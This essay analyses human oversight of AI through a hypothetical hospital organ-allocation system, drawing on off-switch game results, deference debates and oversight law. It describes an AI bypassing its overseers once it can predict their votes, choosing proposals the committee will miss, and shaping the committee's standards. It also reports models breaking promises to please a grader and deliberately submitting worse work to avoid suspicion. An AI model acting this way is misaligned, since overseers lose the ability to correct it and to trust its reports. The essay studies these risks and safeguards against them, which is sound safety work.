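Suppose the hospital's AI never changes what the organ committee cares about. Its reports are complete and honest, and the members revise their standards only by arguing with each other. But the AI can forecast their votes very accurately. No known principle rules this out, as long as the AI doesn't share its forecasts.

The ability to predict overseers could still weaken oversight. The hospital might stop holding meetings when it already knows how the members will decide, and the AI might lose its reason to wait for permission. An AI with aims of its own could also search through thousands of rankings for one that serves those aims and that the members will approve.

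### Replacing the committee with a forecast

Charlie Steiner's remark that a committee is a physical system came from an exchange on LessWrong. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues had argued that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values. Steiner objected that people's answers don't give direct access to an underlying truth. People answer differently in different contexts, and they sometimes disown an answer when asked about it.

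Sophie Bridgers, replying for the group, narrowed the claim to say that an AI's decision fits human values only if people would endorse it under the best conditions. People might need a lot of help to reach those conditions. For example, carefully chosen participants could debate a series of questions, and the AI could turn their answers into a draft constitution, a set of written principles for it to follow. The participants would criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradict each other.

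Steiner agreed that people are the source of information about human values, but didn't think they had to keep meeting. The AI could predict what the committee would say about a proposal and use that prediction as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the real meeting is unnecessary. Steiner thought a real meeting might even be riskier, since an AI could manipulate people in a room more easily than a procedure built into its own decision-making. Steiner also warned against relying on an AI's ignorance of human behaviour to keep it open to correction, because that ignorance won't last.

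Bridgers answered by asking how anyone would know the forecast was accurate. Somebody has to compare it with what people actually conclude. If it proved accurate, people could be consulted less often, but the checks would have to continue because values and AI systems change over time. An AI that recognised it was being tested might also behave differently in use.

Bridgers seems right about this, but the checks might not need many meetings. Suppose the AI forecasts 3,000 votes and the hospital holds real meetings for a random 300 of them, avoiding nine meetings out of ten. If all 300 forecasts are correct, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the AI is wrong in no more than about 1 percent of cases like these.

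A random sample could easily miss all the cases where a new consideration matters. When a member first argues that waiting time should count, for example, it may affect the decision in only a handful of cases. The members have these arguments in meetings, so if they stop meeting, they might never have this one. The AI would then be predicting what they would have come to think if they had kept meeting, and the hospital would have nothing to compare that prediction with.

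### Why an AI might wait for permission

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied an AI that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

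The hospital's AI might be choosing between offering an organ to a patient straight away and proposing it to the committee first. By the members' own standard, the offer is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Doing nothing is worth 0.

- If the AI acts, it can expect (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2.
- If it waits, the committee allows the offer when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so it can expect (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6.

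Waiting therefore gains 4 points over the next best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this gain is always the smaller of the expected harm that the human prevents (here 0.4 × 10 = 4) and the expected benefit that the AI would lose by switching itself off (here 0.6 × 10 = 6). Both are positive whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, so even a fairly confident AI has some reason to wait.

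Suppose the AI also has a forecast of the committee's verdict that is right 90 percent of the time, whichever way the verdict goes. If it makes the offer only when the forecast is favourable, it will make 90 percent of the good offers and 10 percent of the bad ones. Its expected score is then (0.9 × 6) − (0.1 × 4) = 5 points, so waiting gains only 1 point.

| Accuracy of the forecast | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
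|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 99% | 5.9 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 0 |

An AI with a perfect forecast of the committee's decision would gain nothing by waiting for it, so even the slightest loss from delay would lead the AI to act without waiting. If waiting for a meeting meant losing half a point, an AI with a 90 percent accurate forecast would still wait, but one with a 99 percent accurate forecast would not.

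The calculation assumes that the AI shares the committee's goal and that the members judge correctly. If both are true, little goes wrong when the AI stops waiting, because it makes the same offers the committee would have allowed.

If committee members sometimes make mistakes, a well-informed AI has a reason to bypass the committee. Suppose the AI is certain that an offer is worth +10 and expects the committee to block one such offer in ten by mistake. Acting immediately is worth 10, while waiting for the committee's decision is worth 9 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI that is certain what a person wants should wait only if that person never blocks a good action by mistake. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

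They also work out the gain from waiting when the AI's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve:

gain = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here σ² is the AI's uncertainty about the action's true value, and r is how strongly the human's permission responds to that value. μ is the AI's average estimate of the value, and c is the chance that the human overrules that estimate. As the AI learns what people want, σ² shrinks towards zero, and eventually only the loss from being overruled remains. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics.

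Designers could try to keep the AI uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the AI less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. Some uncertainty may remain even if designers don't try to preserve it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if two goals call for the same action, watching a person take it can leave the AI unsure which goal the person has. But this uncertainty gives the AI a reason to wait for the next vote only if the vote might reduce it, which won't happen if the AI already knows how the members will vote.

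### Learning everything and then acting

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes a more general objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty. Its example has three possible goals, which could be standards for allocating organs: life years, waiting time and urgency. The AI gives each a one-third probability of being the right one. It starts with life years, and the staff reach for the off switch. The AI infers that life years was wrong and that the other two are equally likely.

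Suppose an AI doesn't know which of two standards is right, and a compromise between them would score 5 by either one. The staff know the right standard and would score 7 by following it without the AI's help. If these were the only options, the AI should let the staff switch it off. But it could score 10 by avoiding being switched off, studying the staff until it knows which standard is right, and then applying that standard more skilfully than they could. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain.

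The staff might be happy with a score of 10. The danger is that the right standard may not be on the AI's list. If the staff care about fairness between regions, which the designers left out, the AI will study them carefully, settle on the closest standard on its list, and then have no reason to take further input from them.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short debate about this between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made the objection. Russell replied that the AI will wait for permission unless it is certain what the human will decide, in which case it is indifferent to waiting. He said it also needs permission to stay switched on and observe people, unless doing so is guaranteed to be harmless. He added that the AI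 could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had assigned the true goal zero probability. He argued that if the closest goal they had allowed for were only 0.1 percent off, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible value, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop asking, even if it is still uncertain, when more evidence isn't worth the effort of collecting. He also expects any learning rule people can currently write down to end up far from what they value. Even a perfect rule wouldn't produce an AI that let people switch it off, though nobody would need to. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the two mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

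Russell's reply concedes a lot if AI can predict human decisions. An AI with a perfect forecast is "already certain what the human will decide." People would then depend on its having the right goal, though making it wait was meant to protect them if it didn't. The 0.1 percent may also be optimistic, because a formula missing only one term, waiting time, could put the wrong patient first in most close cases.

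In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines what happens when an AI has the wrong goal. In one game, the AI has a 10 percent chance of a sign error that makes it score a terrible outcome as an excellent one. The error matters half the time, and when it does, the game loses 50 points whatever people tell the AI to do. That lowers the game's expected value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points, while the best possible result is worth only 2. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to obey it. Forcing the AI to obey does help, but not when Carey also gives it a way to avoid the situation in which the switch works.

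Carey picked numbers that make the game a losing one. If the chance of a sign error were 1 percent, the game would be worth playing even without a switch. But the faulty AI would ignore the switch no matter how rare the fault was.

Other researchers had proposed that an AI should obey people for a trial period, test how well its model predicts their instructions, and act independently only if the model does well. In another example, Carey imagines an AI in such a trial that can't tell two actions apart. The hospital's AI might record "offer the organ" whether or not the doctors repeated a blood test first. It would predict "offer" correctly every time, pass its trial, and then make every offer without the test.

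Carey prefers to build in a small, carefully verified piece of code that can shut the system down even if the rest is faulty, and to give the system no incentive to remove it. This fails if that code has a fault, and Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work, but a short shutdown module is much easier to check than everything an AI believes about human values.

### Choosing what will pass

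An AI that waits for permission can still choose what to ask permission for. Suppose it has an aim that the committee would reject, such as favouring patients whose insurers pay the hospital more, and it can draft 1,000 rankings that serve this aim. The members would notice the problem in 990 of the rankings. If the AI submitted one at random, it would have a 1 percent chance of success. If it could forecast the members' verdicts perfectly, it would submit one of the ten they would miss and always succeed.

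The AI wouldn't need to predict the committee's decisions perfectly. Suppose the committee would pass 10 of 1,000 bad rankings, and the AI recognised 8 of those 10 but wrongly expected 10 of the other 990 to pass. If it submitted one of these 18 candidates at random, its chance of success would be 44 percent, compared with 1 percent if it chose from all 1,000. The committee would be as careful as before, but testing its members on randomly chosen bad rankings would badly overstate how well they could catch this AI.

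This is also a problem for Steiner's proposal. An AI can easily consult a simulated committee thousands of times before each decision. If it is looking for approval, it will find whatever the simulated members overlook, without having to manipulate anyone.

The AI needs a reason to seek approval instead of good rankings, and training could supply one, because it rewards whatever the grader scores highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens. This is hard to test because a model that seeks its grader's approval behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

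The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals in which the automated grader preferred one thing and users or developers preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the preferences, and compared the copies' behaviour. They used training because a capable model might not believe preferences stated in a prompt, or might suspect a test and act accordingly.

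The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, though it worked less well on the model trained to please users. They then applied it to snapshots of o3, an older OpenAI model, from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job.

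| How often the model broke its promise | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late snapshot kept its promise mainly when it thought that doing so would score well. It had broken the promise about 87 percent of the time even before reading any documents, so most of the difference came from its new belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

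A similar trend appeared in coding style, where nothing moral was at stake. Across 14 sets of tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader on choices such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. The evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets.

These models were unfinished, and they learned the grader's preferences from documents instead of working them out. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model take its grader's verdict into account, but not that the model could predict a human committee. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case Anthropic reported, in which a model gained access to the correct answers without permission. It predicted that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so it deliberately submitted a worse solution.

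One defence is to make part of the check unpredictable. The hospital could pick one approved ranking in twenty at random and have outside doctors examine it thoroughly, using records that the AI didn't prepare. The AI could know the odds without knowing which rankings the hospital would pick. Even if the doctors always found the problem, a bad ranking would go undetected 19 times in 20, so to deter the AI, the penalty would have to be more than 19 times the gain from success. The defence also assumes that the AI responds to penalties and that the outside doctors don't share the committee's blind spots.

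### What people still add

The human check is most useful where people notice the AI's mistakes. Jain and colleagues found such cases in their fact-checking study. They ran their AI rater 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence by how often it gave the same answer. People took over on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and a majority vote of people was right 71.3 percent of the time. Combining the two raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent.

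Showing raters the AI's search results and quotations improved their judgement on the difficult sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to the 91.3 percent mentioned earlier. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and conclusion led them to follow the AI when it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate.

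A broader test found a much smaller benefit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. They used 952 of them to score combinations of human and AI judgements. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 percent of these correctly, a majority vote of people 49.9 percent, and the best combination 69.3 percent. The gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

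People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would have given an accuracy of roughly 78 percent. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception questions, which matter most for oversight, it was no better than chance. When people saw the AI's two best answers, they improved significantly on questions that the AI got right but not on those it got wrong.

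Xu and colleagues tested ordinary online workers, and specialists might have added more. But GPT-5-mini is weak by current standards, and a stronger model would probably leave people fewer mistakes to catch. Every question in both experiments had an answer key, so neither could measure what people contribute by deciding what the standard should be, as a committee with no answer key does when it chooses how much waiting time should count.

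### Information and authority

When a hospital committee votes on which patient should get an organ, the hospital learns something about who should get it, or at least about what the members want. The vote also settles the matter. If an AI could predict the vote perfectly, the hospital would learn nothing new from it, but a forecast isn't a vote, so the committee would still have the authority to decide.

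The off-switch game treats the human's decision only as information, so an AI that can already predict the decision has no reason to wait for it. An AI built to respect authority would wait for its overseers to decide, even if it knew what they would decide and disagreed. Carey's shutdown module is a crude version of this, since it obeys an instruction without inferring anything from it about human values.

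Authority does little good without information, though. The committee in the insurance example has the final say over every ranking, but it approves a bad one because it can't see what is wrong. The committee can also use its authority badly. If the AI is right more often than the committee is, some patients will die because the committee overruled it.

AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about whether people should give up control to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once an AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars,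 which they say people should use once statistics show they are safer than human drivers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, Newsweek, 2026).

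Amodei rejected the Axios account as absurd, and wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. Castro notes that the executives may disagree less in practice than they sound. Mills reports that Amodei had said before the dispute that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

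The car example is a good argument for delegation where people agree on the standard and can measure success. Nearly everyone wants to arrive without a crash, and the passenger still chooses the destination. The argument is weaker where people disagree about the goal, because no equivalent of accident statistics can show that an AI has given waiting time the right weight. Wang and Altman's position also has a gap, because a general commitment to human control doesn't settle which decisions people should keep when keeping them means more people die.

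Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but hard to apply. Predicting whether a patient's body will reject an organ is a task, while deciding how much waiting time should count is a small act of governing. An AI that ranks patients does both, and after several thousand rankings it has in effect set a policy. The committee could separate the two by choosing the weights itself and asking the AI only for medical forecasts, which the hospital could check against patients' outcomes. The members would then set the standard, even if the AI could have predicted the members' choice of weights.

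## Whether oversight survives when AI shapes the overseers' standards

Even if the committee chooses the weights, the AI may have shaped the members' ideas about what the weights should be. Suppose the members now judge its rankings by a standard they picked up from its reports. They still meet, can reject any ranking, and can have the system switched off. We need to know what oversight requires before we can say what they have lost.

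### The conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. It argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. The last column applies these conditions to a captured committee.

| Condition | What it means | Does a captured committee meet it? |
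|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Yes |
| Self-control | She can decide what to do and then do it | Yes |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which results would be best | Only in part |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do the job properly | Arguably |

An overseer loses causal power if the stop button is broken, and self-control if the job is too dull for anyone to stay alert. Sterz and colleagues illustrate unfitting intentions with a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. They say that the three conditions other than fitting intentions together make a person morally responsible for what happens. All four conditions come in degrees, and the paper leaves open how much of each is enough.

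Suppose the organ AI favours patients with good insurance. For years its reports have described such patients as responsible people who plan ahead, and the members have come to feel that these people deserve organs more. The off switch works, and the members are alert and know every patient's file, but they no longer see anything to object to in the rankings. Sterz and colleagues note that some risks are impossible to assess without knowledge of norms. The members have lost this knowledge, which is part of epistemic access.

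One could also say that the members have lost their fitting intentions. They still sincerely want the right patients to get organs, but in one sense they no longer want what the public appointed them to want. Either way, a hospital that tested the switch, trained the members and asked about their motives would find nothing wrong.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose half of the AI's rankings are good by the committee's original standard, and a reviewer approves 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. Out of 100 rankings, she approves 45 good ones and 10 bad ones, so an approved ranking has about an 82 percent chance of being good (45 out of 55).

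Now suppose the AI shapes her standard until she approves 80 percent of the bad rankings. She approves 45 good ones and 40 bad ones, so a ranking she approves has only a 53 percent chance of being good, compared with 50 percent without any review.

Adding reviewers seems like a remedy. If five people judge independently and all must approve, a good ranking passes 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), while a bad one originally passed only 0.03 percent of the time (0.2⁵).

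| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer approves | 82% | 53% |
| Five reviewers all approve | Over 99.9% | 64% |

The five reviewers do so much worse after the shift because they have all shifted together. The hospital would now need 13 reviewers to agree to get as much assurance as one used to give, and 13 reviewers would agree on only a quarter of the good rankings. Even 64 percent is probably too high, because it assumes that the reviewers still make their mistakes independently. People who learned the same standard from the same reports will tend to accept the same bad rankings. If they always voted alike, five reviewers would give no more assurance than one.

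The hospital might also mistake the shift for an improvement in the AI's rankings. The approval rate rises from 55 to 85 percent. Anyone who assumed the reviewers were as strict as before would calculate that 93 percent of the rankings are now good, although the true figure is still half.

### When the standard changed for good reasons

These figures judge rankings by the original standard, which may have been wrong. Suppose the AI persuaded the members to count waiting time, and that waiting time should count. The 40 "bad" rankings they now approve might be the ones that treat long-waiting patients fairly. If so, all 85 approved rankings could be good by the better standard. With the same votes, the chance that an approved ranking is good would then be 100 percent instead of 53 percent.

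To settle this, an auditor would have to look at how the members came to change their minds, as most tests of legitimate change require, because a vote count wouldn't show that. She would probably start with the records.

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a monitor that reads an AI's entire internal record to check whether the AI still pursues the goal people gave it. They prove that the monitor cannot always be right if two possible histories leave exactly the same record, but the AI kept its goal in one and drifted from it in the other. The monitor must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong in one case. More monitors reading the same record would have the same problem.

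Li and colleagues give the everyday example of a reference in a bibliography, which can look perfect whether or not the cited paper exists. Checking that it exists requires a search outside the document. They call the point where such outside information or human judgement enters a system an "anchor".

The proof takes a few lines and applies to any AI, however large. Its practical importance depends on whether such pairs of histories can really occur, which Li and colleagues say must be established for each system.

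The paper doesn't discuss whether somebody has steered the people who set the goal. Applying its result to them goes beyond the paper, but the same reasoning works. Suppose an AI at each of two hospitals shows the whole committee the twelve stories of deaths on the waiting list that persuaded Petra. Both committees start to count waiting time, and their reports, minutes and votes match word for word. The first hospital's file contained only those stories, but the second's also contained twelve that pointed the other way, which the AI left out, as it did with Petra. An auditor who reads only the reports, minutes and votes can't tell which committee was steered and which reasoned its way to the change, but she could if she opened the files.

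The hospital could solve this problem by recording what the AI had available as well as what it showed. Other cases are harder. Li and colleagues compare the AI's conduct with a goal that people have authorised, but in these cases the people's own goal is in doubt, so asking them would not help. The framework also treats an authorised change of goal as a new reference point and measures later drift from there, so if a captured committee formally adopted the standard the AI favours, the measured drift would be zero. Li and colleagues accept that their framework can't judge whether a goal is legitimate, and leave that to society.

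The paper also works out how often someone should check a long task. If each step has a 95 percent chance of being right when the earlier ones were, 13 steps is the longest stretch with at least an even chance of no errors. If someone checks a 100-step task every 13 steps, and each check corrects 99 percent of errors, the chance that any check leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the share of errors the checkers correct. The reviewers originally rejected 80 percent of bad rankings, and if the checkers corrected that share of errors, the upper limit would be 56 percent. After the shift, the reviewers reject only 20 percent. If the checkers corrected that share, the limit would be 98 percent, even if they checked after every step.

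### When approvals train the system

Weakened overseers could also make the AI worse, because developers use approvals as training data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes this as a "potential" feedback loop. An alert overseer reads a plan closely and may withhold approval, while a tired one may approve it because the explanation reads smoothly. If developers count careless approvals as successes alongside careful ones, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next overseer less careful, and her approvals go into the next round of training. Developers can cause this without intending to if they measure approval when they want well-scrutinised work.

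Before the shift, a good ranking was 70 percentage points more likely than a bad one to be approved, but afterwards the gap was only 10 points. If a confident tone also adds 10 points, training will reward the AI as much for sounding confident as for ranking patients well.

Ratings that are supposed to come from humans can also come from AI. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

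Nobody has yet shown the whole loop in a deployed system, although there is evidence for parts of it, such as users' preference for flattering answers. The paper is also mainly about people who are tired or out of practice, and many of its remedies suit that problem, such as enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and planting known errors in the AI's output to see whether the overseer notices. A rested reviewer will read more carefully, but if she has come to think that well-insured patients deserve organs more, she will still approve rankings that favour them.

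Planting errors would reveal more, because a captured committee should miss them even when it is alert. But members who revised their standard for good reasons might also accept a ranking that the old standard counted as an error, so the test works best with errors that nobody would defend under either standard.

### How much of oversight depends on contested values

Many errors, such as forged waiting times, software that crashes and an AI that contacts families after being told not to, are errors whether or not waiting time should count. Li and colleagues think people may hardly need to intervene while the system runs for tasks such as checking proofs or reconciling accounts, where a program can test every output against a specification.

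Shaping can do considerably less damage once this objection is taken into account. Suppose four in five of the bad rankings contain a factual error, which the reviewer still catches 80 percent of the time, and her changed standard affects only the rest. She now approves 16 of the 50 bad rankings instead of 40. A ranking she approves has a 74 percent chance of being good, not far below the original 82 percent.

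People still have to write the specification, though, and they write it according to their standards. A program can check whether the AI used the approved weights, but not whether the committee should have approved them.

People also catch factual errors less reliably than the objection assumes. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a November 2026 trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90 percent to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only 12.5 percent volunteered that the system had got worse. It was a laboratory task, more than a third of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. But nobody disputed which answers were correct, so oversight can fail badly even when nobody's values change.

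Disagreement among overseers is another reason for optimism, because an AI that sways some of them may not sway others. How much this helps depends on the voting rule. Suppose the AI shifts three of the five reviewers. If all five must approve, a ranking they approve still has a 97 percent chance of being good, because the two unmoved reviewers block most of the bad ones. If a simple majority is enough, the AI can ignore the most stubborn reviewers, and the chance falls from 94 percent before the shift to 60 percent after it.

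Institutions such as hospitals change their rules slowly, which gives critics time to notice a problem. But a bad allocation rule that took five years to adopt may take another five to remove, and people inside the hospital may find it harder to notice a change spread over years. Comparison with other hospitals would normally expose an odd standard, but it doesn't help much if they all use the same AI.

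The most serious objection is that AI may improve people's standards. An AI that has read the arguments of every transplant committee in the world could easily supply a good one that this committee has missed. Protecting the members from its influence would then leave patients with a worse rule. Not every influence is therefore a loss, but the AI still needs to be checked. A student can use the standards she learned from a teacher to criticise that teacher, but not if she revises them each time the teacher does something new. Similarly, the committee can oversee the AI only if the committee's standard, wherever it came from, stays the same long enough that the AI's next ranking could fail to meet it.

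### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output, a tendency known as automation bias. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its author has since updated, the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

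Awareness of automation bias helps a reviewer who would reject a ranking if she stopped to think. It doesn't help a captured reviewer, because when she compares the ranking with her own judgement, the two agree. Sterz and colleagues studied a nearly final text of the Act and found clear counterparts in Article 14 to causal power, self-control and epistemic access, but little about fitting intentions, because the law concerns what people do. In *The oversight paradox*, the World Economic Forum makes the related point that a regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that she will have the skill to know when she should.

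*Article 14* also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm certain systems' identifications of a person before anyone acts on them, with possible exceptions for police and border control. With the figures used above, two independent approvals would imply a 95 percent chance that a ranking is good before the shift and 56 percent after it. The rule makes sense for identification, where there is a correct answer and two people may notice different things, but it would do little against a change in standards that both people share.

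The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights came closer to the problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a September report that calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". In Crick's summary, a person who reviews an automated decision should be well informed, and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission, power and time to act on that view.

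Unlike Article 14's clause on automation bias, this requires independence, but only in the review of a single decision. A committee member could write down her view of tonight's patients before opening the AI's ranking, and so appear fully independent, even though five years of reports had taught her what to look for. The principle could extend to her case if regulators asked where reviewers' standards came from as well as whether they had seen the answer. For now it is only a recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

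Colorado has gone further in one respect than Article 14, which tells overseers to watch out for AI's influence. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains that under hiring rules adopted in November, the state will presume that an AI's score materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed the score before or while deciding. An employer who disagrees needs evidence, such as what else the recruiter looked at, how long she had and whether she could overrule the score. But the presumption applies only if someone saw a score for that applicant. It would seem not to cover a recruiter who had learned what a good candidate looks like from 5,000 earlier scores and then judged the next applicant without a score.

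### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A hospital could keep a few doctors away from the AI and send them a sample of its rankings. In the calculation, one such reviewer gives 82 percent assurance, compared with 64 percent from five reviewers whose standards have shifted. Requiring all six to approve would raise the figure to 89 percent.

If she disagrees with the committee, however, the hospital learns only that their standards differ. She may have kept a sound standard that the others lost, or they may have heard a good argument that she hasn't. The hospital could give her the committee's arguments and the whole file to see whether the arguments persuade her, but she would then no longer be unexposed. Unexposed people may also be hard to find, since doctors read journals, talk to colleagues and use AI at home.

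The members could also record their views before they consult the AI. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing overseers the output only after they have made up their minds about a case, so that it can't anchor their judgement. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who formed their own view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first, and they did worse when the AI had become useless (52 percent correct compared with 65). But this was one small study of diagnosis, and it didn't test whether recording a standard would protect it from the AI's influence.

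For standards, the more useful record is probably a statement the members write before the hospital installs the system, explaining what they think should count and why. It would give an auditor something the AI didn't influence. The auditor could use it to see that the standard had changed, but not whether the change was good. Treating the statement as binding would prevent good revisions along with bad ones, but if the members could reinterpret it freely, the hospital would soon find that phrases like "fair to all patients" fit almost any ranking.

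The hospital could also use one AI to advise the committee and another to produce the rankings the committee reviews. The adviser would still shape the members' standards, but it would not be advising them on its own rankings. This targets capture, which means depending on the system under review. The separation may protect the committee less than it appears to if one company built both systems, or if both were trained on the same text and the same approvals, because two models with the same leanings could push the committee in the same direction without coordinating. A rival company's model would be a better adviser, though it might share many of those leanings too.

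Designers could instead try to make the AI avoid changing people. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed penalising recommender systems for moving users' preferences outside a range considered safe. A model learns from past data how preferences respond to recommendations, then estimates how far a new system would move them outside that range. In simulations, the penalty reduced manipulative behaviour while the system still kept users engaged.

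In the hospital example, suppose one report layout gains 6 extra approvals a year and moves the committee's weight on waiting time by 0.5, while another gains 4 and moves it by 0.1. If the AI earns 1 point per approval and loses 10 per unit of movement, the first layout scores 1 and the second scores 3, so the AI chooses the second. But it would lose the same 5 points for moving the weight by 0.5 with a sound argument. To avoid penalising good changes, the designers would have to decide which changes are good. Calculating the penalty also requires a model that can predict how people's preferences respond to the AI, and anyone who removed the penalty could use that model to steer those preferences.

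Finally, a hospital could let AI apply the standard but let only people change it. Li and colleagues recommend this for tasks that involve setting goals, such as making policy or planning research. The AI may analyse and advise, but whoever has authority over the goal decides whether to revise it. This stops an AI from quietly changing the weights because it predicts that the committee will want them changed. It also gives each revision a date and a list of the people who voted for it, so others can ask them for their reasons.

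An AI that only advises a hospital committee may still have a great deal of influence over how its members vote, and the better its advice has been, the less reason they have to resist it. The hospital could require the members to debate any revision of its standards without the AI's reports in front of them and to publish their reasons. But a committee whose judgement the AI had already shaped would do both in good faith and still adopt the standard the AI favours. The procedure therefore also needs people outside the committee, such as patients, other hospitals or a court, who can challenge the revision and have it overturned.
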